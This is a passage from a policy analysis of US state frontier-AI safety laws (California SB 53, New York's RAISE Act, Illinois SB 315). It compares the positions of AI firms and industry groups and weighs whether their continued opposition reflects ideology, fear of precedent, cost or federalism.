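The table compares each group's response to the lighter bills in 2025 with its latest documented position on state laws.

| Company or group | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53; welcomed the final RAISE Act | Supported SB 315; opposed SB 3444 |
| OpenAI | Sought another way to comply with SB 53; welcomed the final RAISE Act | Disavowed SB 3444's shield; supported SB 315; asked for a stricter SB 53 |
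| Meta | Called SB 53 a positive step after signing | No reported position on SB 315 |
| Google, Microsoft | No recorded position on SB 53 | No reported position on SB 315 |
| xAI | No recorded position on SB 53 | No reported position on SB 315; sued over Colorado's AI Act |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Backed the campaign against RAISE | The network it backs opposed SB 315 |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto of RAISE | Asked for a veto of SB 315, or of its audits |
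| CCIA | Opposed SB 53 unless amended; asked for a veto of RAISE | Asked for a veto of SB 315 and a study of audits |
| TechNet | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Objected to SB 315's audits |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed SB 53 and RAISE | Opposed SB 315 |
| CTA | Opposed SB 53 | Asked Illinois to wait |
| BSA | Opposed SB 53 | Opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 |

Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to file a disclosure statement to operate in New York, so filing one will reveal little about whether a company supports the law.

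The state laws have also changed the bargaining in Congress. In May, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was offering mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer argued that this deal had become untenable once Illinois required audits, because safety advocates would now want at least as much from a federal law. Wisor said the advocates had "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

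OpenAI was open to that kind of exchange. In July, Lehane called the proposals by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, "a productive step forward", but did not commit OpenAI to every provision. In August he told the Guardian that a national law should include a mechanism for pausing development. By September he was asking for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common testing, independent assessments and incident reports. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised safety standards, and that Congress should pass one before it adjourned.

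In December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz had proposed federal rules that would require much less of developers. Anthropic had already said that it could accept a federal transparency standard that overrode state laws. All three companies were willing to let Congress override state laws, but OpenAI had moved much closer to Anthropic on what developers should have to do in return.

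## Does opposition to the lighter bills show ideology or fear of precedent?

Some of SB 1047's opponents softened their stances as the state bills became lighter, and others did not. The table compares the main organizations' positions on each bill. Entries for the RAISE Act refer to the text that passed in June 2025 unless they mention the final law. "None recorded" does not mean an organization was neutral.

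| Organization | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Supported | No official position; welcomed the final law | Supported | More supportive |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position; asked for another way to comply | Silent; welcomed the final law | Supported | Softened |
| Meta | Critical | Silent until the signing, then positive | Lobbied; position unknown | None recorded | Softened on SB 53, otherwise silent |
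| Google | Critical | None recorded | Lobbied; position unknown | None recorded | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unclear | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |
| xAI | Musk in favor | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | No formal position | Opposed | Network it backs opposed | Held, and spent far more |
| CalChamber | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | None recorded | None recorded | Softened |
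| TechNet | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | None recorded | Objected to the audits | Softened |
| CCIA | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto | Softened only on SB 53 |
| NetChoice | Opposed | None recorded | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto, or no audits | Held, with narrower objections by 2026 |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Asked for a veto | Opposed | Held |
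| AI Alliance | Asked for a veto | None recorded | Opposed | None recorded | Held on RAISE |
| NVCA | Asked for a veto | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |

None of these organizations clearly took a harder line on a lighter bill than on a stricter one. CCIA asked for amendments to SB 53, the mildest of the four bills, and for vetoes of the other three. Andreessen Horowitz escalated its methods but did not harden its position. It fought SB 1047 mainly with letters and essays, but by February 2026 it had given $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, although that money funded races across the country, not just the fight over RAISE.

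### What each explanation predicts

Continued opposition has at least six possible explanations, and several may apply to the same organization. They imply different reactions from an opponent when legislators weaken a bill.

| Explanation | Expected reaction to a lighter bill |
| --- | --- |
| Ideological opposition | Keep opposing it as long as it restrains AI development at all |
| Precedent strategy | Keep opposing it, perhaps harder, because a mild bill is easier to pass and copy |
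| Cost to the firm or its investments | Oppose it less as it gets cheaper, and stop once they are exempt |
| Sincere objection to terms | Stop when legislators change the terms the opponent named |
| Bargaining | Ask for more after each concession, then accept the final text |
| An association's duty to its most reluctant members | Move later than most members do, and stay opposed while an important one objects |

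CalChamber and TechNet stopped demanding a veto once Wiener had dropped liability from the bill, as we would expect if they sincerely objected to its terms. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 looks more like bargaining. It asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own rules, got only a small part of that, and then spoke well of the result.

Ideology and fear of precedent are harder to tell apart, because both predict continued opposition. These explanations matter most for the organizations that stayed opposed, above all Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress.

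### The belief that slowing AI costs lives

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the ideological case four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He reasoned that lasting growth has to come from technology because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else. On this view, the public bears most of the loss when technology slows down.

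Andreessen then applied this to AI, writing that because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder". Anyone who believes this has a reason to oppose even a safety law that costs companies very little, if it slows development slightly. The manifesto also lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what it describes as a long campaign against technology. It calls the precautionary principle, which holds back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe, "deeply immoral".

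Andreessen's argument counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause but not the deaths that AI might cause. A law that delayed a model by a week and prevented a mass-casualty attack could save lives overall, even by his accounting. The argument also applies poorly to SB 53, which requires no delay, since a developer may publish its report on a model on the day of release.

The manifesto is weak evidence of why the firm lobbied as it did. Andreessen does not discuss any bill in it and calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Its list of enemies also includes regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels, which are closer to what the firm's lobbyists talk about.

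Those lobbyists follow a milder rule, "regulate use, do not regulate development". Matt Perault explained it in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 a16z podcast. Under this rule, prosecutors and regulators would pursue people who use AI to commit crimes or to violate civil rights or consumer protection law, while developers could build models without special rules. Perault complained that almost everyone hears only the part about not regulating development.

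Perault defended the rule by saying that the legal system is designed to deal with harm after it happens. Nobody would want the government to act against people because a test predicted that they might commit a crime. But governments often require precautions before any harm happens, as with building codes and drug trials. SB 53 also penalizes developers for hiding, breaking or lying about their safety plans, not for what their models might do.

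Perault made a better argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a mid-2025 interview, saying that publishing safety protocols might prevent very few incidents, in which case the law would burden developers for little benefit. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, agreed that such plans were not a strong barrier but said they would keep the public from "flying blind". Labenz also asked what use a fine would be after a disaster on the scale of COVID. Perault replied that society had not put new limits on biological research after the pandemic. This was a poor example, because American law already restricts who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and laboratories have to take precautions before anything escapes.

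The firm's rule is less absolute than the manifesto. Perault said on the September podcast that existing law was "a good place to start" but "probably not where we end", and that new policy should address the risks AI adds to existing ones. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, could not think of a case in which it had argued for no regulation. A strict ideologue would not make Perault's concession. But in practice the rule and the manifesto lead to the same position on SB 53, because the duty to publish a safety plan falls on developers.

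### The fear that other states will copy and tighten

Opponents used the precedent argument from the start. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, Midha warned that if the bill passed, it would "set a precedent for other states". SB 1047 was strict, so the firm had reason to oppose other states copying it unchanged. To make the same argument against a mild bill, an opponent also has to expect legislators to tighten it later.

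Perault described that expectation on the September podcast, saying that people in policy meetings would propose a disclosure requirement and then have companies do "a little bit more and a little bit more". In a16z's 2026 discussion of federal policy, McCune called some harmless-looking proposals "wolves in sheep's clothing" that people use as "beachheads". McCune was responding to Perault's description of voluntary certification, so the remark may not have been about SB 53. Earlier, though, McCune had said that disclosure frameworks like SB 53's seem "fairly innocuous" but in fact keep out companies with fewer lawyers.

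After Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network raised a different worry in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*. It noted that some people hoped the law would become a template for Congress, but argued that states that move first on a new technology often complicate and delay a national solution.

People who want stricter laws have given opponents reason to fear a precedent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called the law "a first step" and said that "mere transparency is insufficient". Bores and Gounardes, the sponsors of RAISE, also wanted to go further than California. Within ten months of SB 53's signing, New York had adopted most of the law's text with higher fines and a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois had added audits.

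But SB 53 also weakened New York's law, because Hochul copied it to replace a stricter bill. Without a mild law to copy, she would have had to sign the stricter bill, veto it or write her own compromise. An opponent who cared only about precedent could therefore support a mild bill so that other states copy it. OpenAI did roughly this in 2026, when it backed matching state laws under the name "reverse federalism".

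So fear of precedent does not always lead to opposition. Fighting a mild bill makes sense if the likely alternative is no law anywhere, or if later states will probably add to whatever they copy. But it may backfire if the alternative is a stricter bill in another large state.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a firm opposes SB 53 and that only ideology or precedent strategy could explain it. Before the firm takes a position, the two explanations are equally likely. All the numbers in this example are invented. An ideological firm would oppose the bill with a probability of 0.90, and a firm worried about precedent with a probability of 0.85. Once the firm has opposed the bill, the probability that its motive is ideological is:

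0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The firm's opposition raises the probability of ideology only from 50 to 51 percent, because both motives made opposition very likely. Even if the firm opposed ten such state bills, and each counted as independent evidence, the probability would reach only 64 percent. In practice it would be lower, because the bills would not be independent.

Now suppose Congress offers the same duties in a federal law that overrides the states. An ideological firm should still object, since the law restrains developers just as much, so it accepts with a probability of only 0.2. A firm that mainly feared copying and tightening by the states accepts with a probability of 0.8. If the firm accepts, the probability that precedent was its motive is:

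(0.85 × 0.8) / (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) ≈ 0.79

If the firm refuses, the probability of ideology rises to about 81 percent. One response to a federal proposal is therefore better evidence of motive than ten letters against state bills. The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, evidence can separate the two motives only if they would lead the firm to act differently.

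### Would they accept the same duties from Congress?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that is close to the federal law in the example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, much as SB 53 does, and to report incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as in SB 53. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

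The draft's audit requirements are stricter than those in any of the state laws. A large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and then every six months. The auditor would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, while Illinois mainly requires a check that the developer did what it promised. The sponsors wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that auditors would review whether safety practices are "real and effective".

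The draft is a fair test of opponents' motives only if it would replace the state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would leave Illinois's SB 315 in place, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 to be among the laws it affected most. The draft's wording fits the Forum's reading better. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the draft, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Opponents who feared that states would tighten their laws would want that ceiling, at least for three years.

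Within days of asking Illinois's governor to veto SB 315, NetChoice called the federal discussion draft "commendable" and "a great start", although it objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to sharing data with auditors. In 2025, NetChoice had told Hochul that making developers describe how they reduce risk was compelled speech. The First Amendment limits Congress too, but NetChoice did not repeat the objection in its statement on the draft. Its opposition to the state bills therefore seems to be more about who makes the rules than a belief that any restraint is harmful. This evidence is not strong, because NetChoice could praise a discussion draft and still fight the duties later.

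TechNet's response reveals less because its president, Linda Moore, did not say whether TechNet accepted the safety duties or the audits. She hoped that the draft would advance the debate and avoid a patchwork of state laws.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal duties of their own, so ideology is an unlikely motive for either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described preemption of state law in much more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them. A company bargaining for protection from state laws might write such a plan, but so might one that expected regulators to work out the technical details. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

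By contrast, Andreessen Horowitz opposed the idea of federal safety duties. In the firm's 2026 discussion, which appears to predate the draft, McCune said Democrats wanted a federal law to include something like SB 53's safety framework. Perault replied that these were "things we would strongly oppose". The firm therefore objected to more than states making the rules and copying one another.

But the firm does not reject every duty on developers. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a national rule requiring developers to disclose basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and license. SB 53 also requires several of these facts in its model reports. The proposed rule omits disclosures about catastrophic risk. The roadmap instead suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control.

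The firm had held much the same position before SB 53 became a transparency bill. Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (April 2025) reported that the firm considered mandatory disclosures "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups and possibly unconstitutional, and was offering a fact sheet as an alternative. By the reasoning in the worked example, the firm's refusal to accept SB 53's framework at the federal level makes ideology a more likely explanation than fear of precedent. But the firm's stated reason was the cost to start-ups, which can be checked against the exemptions in the state laws.

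### Exemptions for small companies

If the firm's main concern is compliance costs for start-ups, it should accept a law that exempts them. Perault told Labenz in 2025 that revenue thresholds were clearly the right way to identify companies that can afford to comply. He disliked RAISE's training-cost threshold and claimed, as the American Innovators Network did, that every start-up would eventually reach it.

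SB 53 and the final RAISE Act then used the kind of threshold Perault preferred. In 2026 he still said that requirements like SB 53's would make it very hard for start-ups to compete.

In the same interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Perault also objected that rules covering only five, ten or fifteen companies were "the thing we fear most", because they would accept a concentrated market and help to create one. That fear is reasonable when applied to a licensing system, or to costly duties that begin before a start-up has any income, but it is a weak argument against a revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a newcomer with little revenue could train a frontier model with only light duties, while its largest rivals would have heavier ones. If the law affected competition at all, it would slightly favor the newcomer.

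Together, the two objections also rule out almost any law legislators could try. If a law covers start-ups, opponents can say it burdens them, and if it covers only large companies, opponents can say it treats the market as closed.

Perault and Ramaswamy cited a study as evidence that regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones. It found that Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. But that law applies to small companies, unlike SB 53's main duties.

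An opponent could reply that legislators may lower the threshold later, but the start-up argument then becomes an argument about precedent. So far, legislators have instead favored smaller developers. Wiener raised SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and the federal draft would exempt developers with less than $50 million in revenue even from the basic duties.

Protecting its current investments does not fully explain the firm's position either. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, which has to comply with the full set of duties, yet OpenAI supported SB 315 while the American Innovators Network opposed it. If money explains the firm's opposition, it is more likely to be future profit from companies that are still small. Perault said the firm wanted AI products that people could trust because its funds last ten years. An investor with that horizon also has more reason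 than most to worry about how a mild law might change.

### Responses to concessions

Other groups besides Andreessen Horowitz also held out after concessions, but their motives are harder to judge. Chamber of Progress opposed all four bills. By 2026, it and NetChoice were objecting mainly to SB 315's audits. That is an objection to the bill's terms, but it does not show that they had accepted safety plans.

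Bores complained to Transformer that Californian venture capital groups would not discuss their "red lines" on RAISE. The refusal he described fits either ideology or fear of precedent, because a group that was bargaining, or that disliked particular terms, would normally say what it needed. But Andreessen Horowitz does discuss terms in other cases. Perault told Labenz which problems with SB 813, a California bill on independent oversight of AI, would have to be fixed before the firm could move closer to supporting it.

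Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is better evidence that the group feared precedent. The group spent most of the money after accepting the rewritten RAISE Act, when the campaign could affect only future laws. An ideological group might also have spent the money then, but it would have had less reason to accept the rewritten law first.

### Liability shields

Opponents' responses to an offer of legal protection can also reveal their motives. A company that mainly wants to avoid costs should welcome a law that protects it from lawsuits. An ideological opponent should welcome unconditional protection but dislike protection that requires developers to submit to safety checks. Fear of precedent gives an opponent no clear reason to welcome or reject either kind.

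OpenAI briefly supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill with a liability shield, which is consistent with wanting to avoid costs. Its support does not look ideological, because OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits the same week it disavowed the shield.

Andreessen Horowitz was more cautious about liability shields. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they joined a private oversight scheme approved by the state. Perault thought it promising that the bill dealt with liability at all, but worried that only large companies could afford to qualify. Start-ups would then have faced lawsuits that their biggest rivals were protected from. By 2026, he was describing such voluntary schemes as close to licensing.

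The firm also does not ask Congress for immunity in its roadmap. It would let states continue to hear injury claims and have judges in negligence cases consider a defendant's good-faith safeguards. This suggests that the firm cares about competition between large and small developers, not just about removing restraints. But SB 813's protection came with outside oversight, so an ideological opponent could have rejected it too.

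### RAISE was not simply a lighter bill

Much of the loudest opposition in 2025 was to the June version of RAISE, which was stricter than SB 53 and in some respects stricter than SB 1047. An organization could ask Hochul to veto a bill with a ban on releases and fines of up to $30 million without objecting to every frontier law. Opposition to SB 315 is also hard to interpret, though less so, because outside audits made it stricter than the laws in California and New York.

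SB 53's final text is therefore the best test of how opponents react to a light bill, but there is much less evidence about it. Chamber of Progress and four other business groups formally opposed it, and the American Innovators Network criticized it after Newsom had signed it. Andreessen Horowitz took no formal position at the time, so the evidence of its view is mostly Perault's remarks in 2026. NetChoice is not in the register. Counting every letter against RAISE as opposition to a light bill would make both ideology and fear of precedent look more common than the evidence shows.

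### A principled federalist would behave the same way

Some people believe that only Congress should set rules for a national market. They would oppose SB 53 but accept the same duties in a federal law, and so would people who oppose SB 53 because they fear the precedent it would set.

To add principled federalism to the worked example, suppose that it, ideology and fear of precedent start out equally likely, and that a federalist would oppose SB 53 with probability 0.8 and accept the federal law with probability 0.9. These numbers are also invented. A firm that opposes SB 53 and accepts the federal law then has an 11 percent chance of being ideological, a 43 percent chance of fearing precedent and a 46 percent chance of being federalist. The federal test makes ideology unlikely but does not distinguish fear of precedent from federalism.

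The preference for federal rules over state ones is sincere. The R Street Institute joined letters against SB 1047 and RAISE, but its *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* argued that federal lawmakers need to set baseline AI safety standards. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed a federal law that would make frontier developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce safety risks, which is the core requirement of SB 53.

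Anyone who opposes state AI laws on the principle that only Congress should decide such questions should also oppose the ones that suit the industry. If NetChoice had opposed Illinois's liability shield on those grounds, that would have been good evidence of principle. Its praise for the federal draft is consistent with both this principle and fear of precedent. OpenAI was not acting on this principle, since it supported both state laws that regulate AI companies and state laws that shield them.

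Federalism is about which government should act, so it cannot explain why Andreessen Horowitz also objects to SB 53's framework in a federal law.

The firm's support for the 2025 moratorium is harder to interpret. The moratorium would have stopped many state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety duties. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that Andreessen shared posts supporting it. McCune later said that the firm might not fully agree with a ten-year pause, but in 2026 still called the attempt the right thing to do. A federalist could support the moratorium, believing that Congress is entitled to leave a national market unregulated, but so would an ideological opponent of regulation.

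### Motives can be mixed

The worked example treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but organizations often have several motives at once. Andreessen's argument makes it especially hard to separate belief from profit. If inventors keep only 2 percent of the value they create, an investor can get rich from a technology and still believe that the public gains far more. The firm could therefore hold its beliefs sincerely and also want weaker rules for profit, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

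Fear of state precedents alone does not explain why Andreessen Horowitz also rejected SB 53's framework for a federal law. Nor does concern about start-ups' current costs explain why the firm kept objecting after legislators had exempted start-ups from the main duties. A strong presumption against regulating development explains both, but the firm was not strictly ideological, since it proposed a federal disclosure rule for developers and conceded that existing law might prove insufficient.

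Trade associations have another reason to stay opposed. If one important member objects strongly to a bill and the others barely care, it is safest for the association to keep opposing it. Its letters may then reflect the views of its most reluctant member more than those of most members. Members do sometimes disagree with their association. OpenAI belongs to BSA but endorsed two California auditing bills that BSA opposed, and NetChoice told Illinois legislators that its views did not necessarily represent those of its members.

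This explanation fits Chamber of Progress less well. The group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, so its opposition to all four bills may reflect its staff's own views. But the partners fund the group and could withdraw that funding, which gives the staff a reason to consider their wishes.
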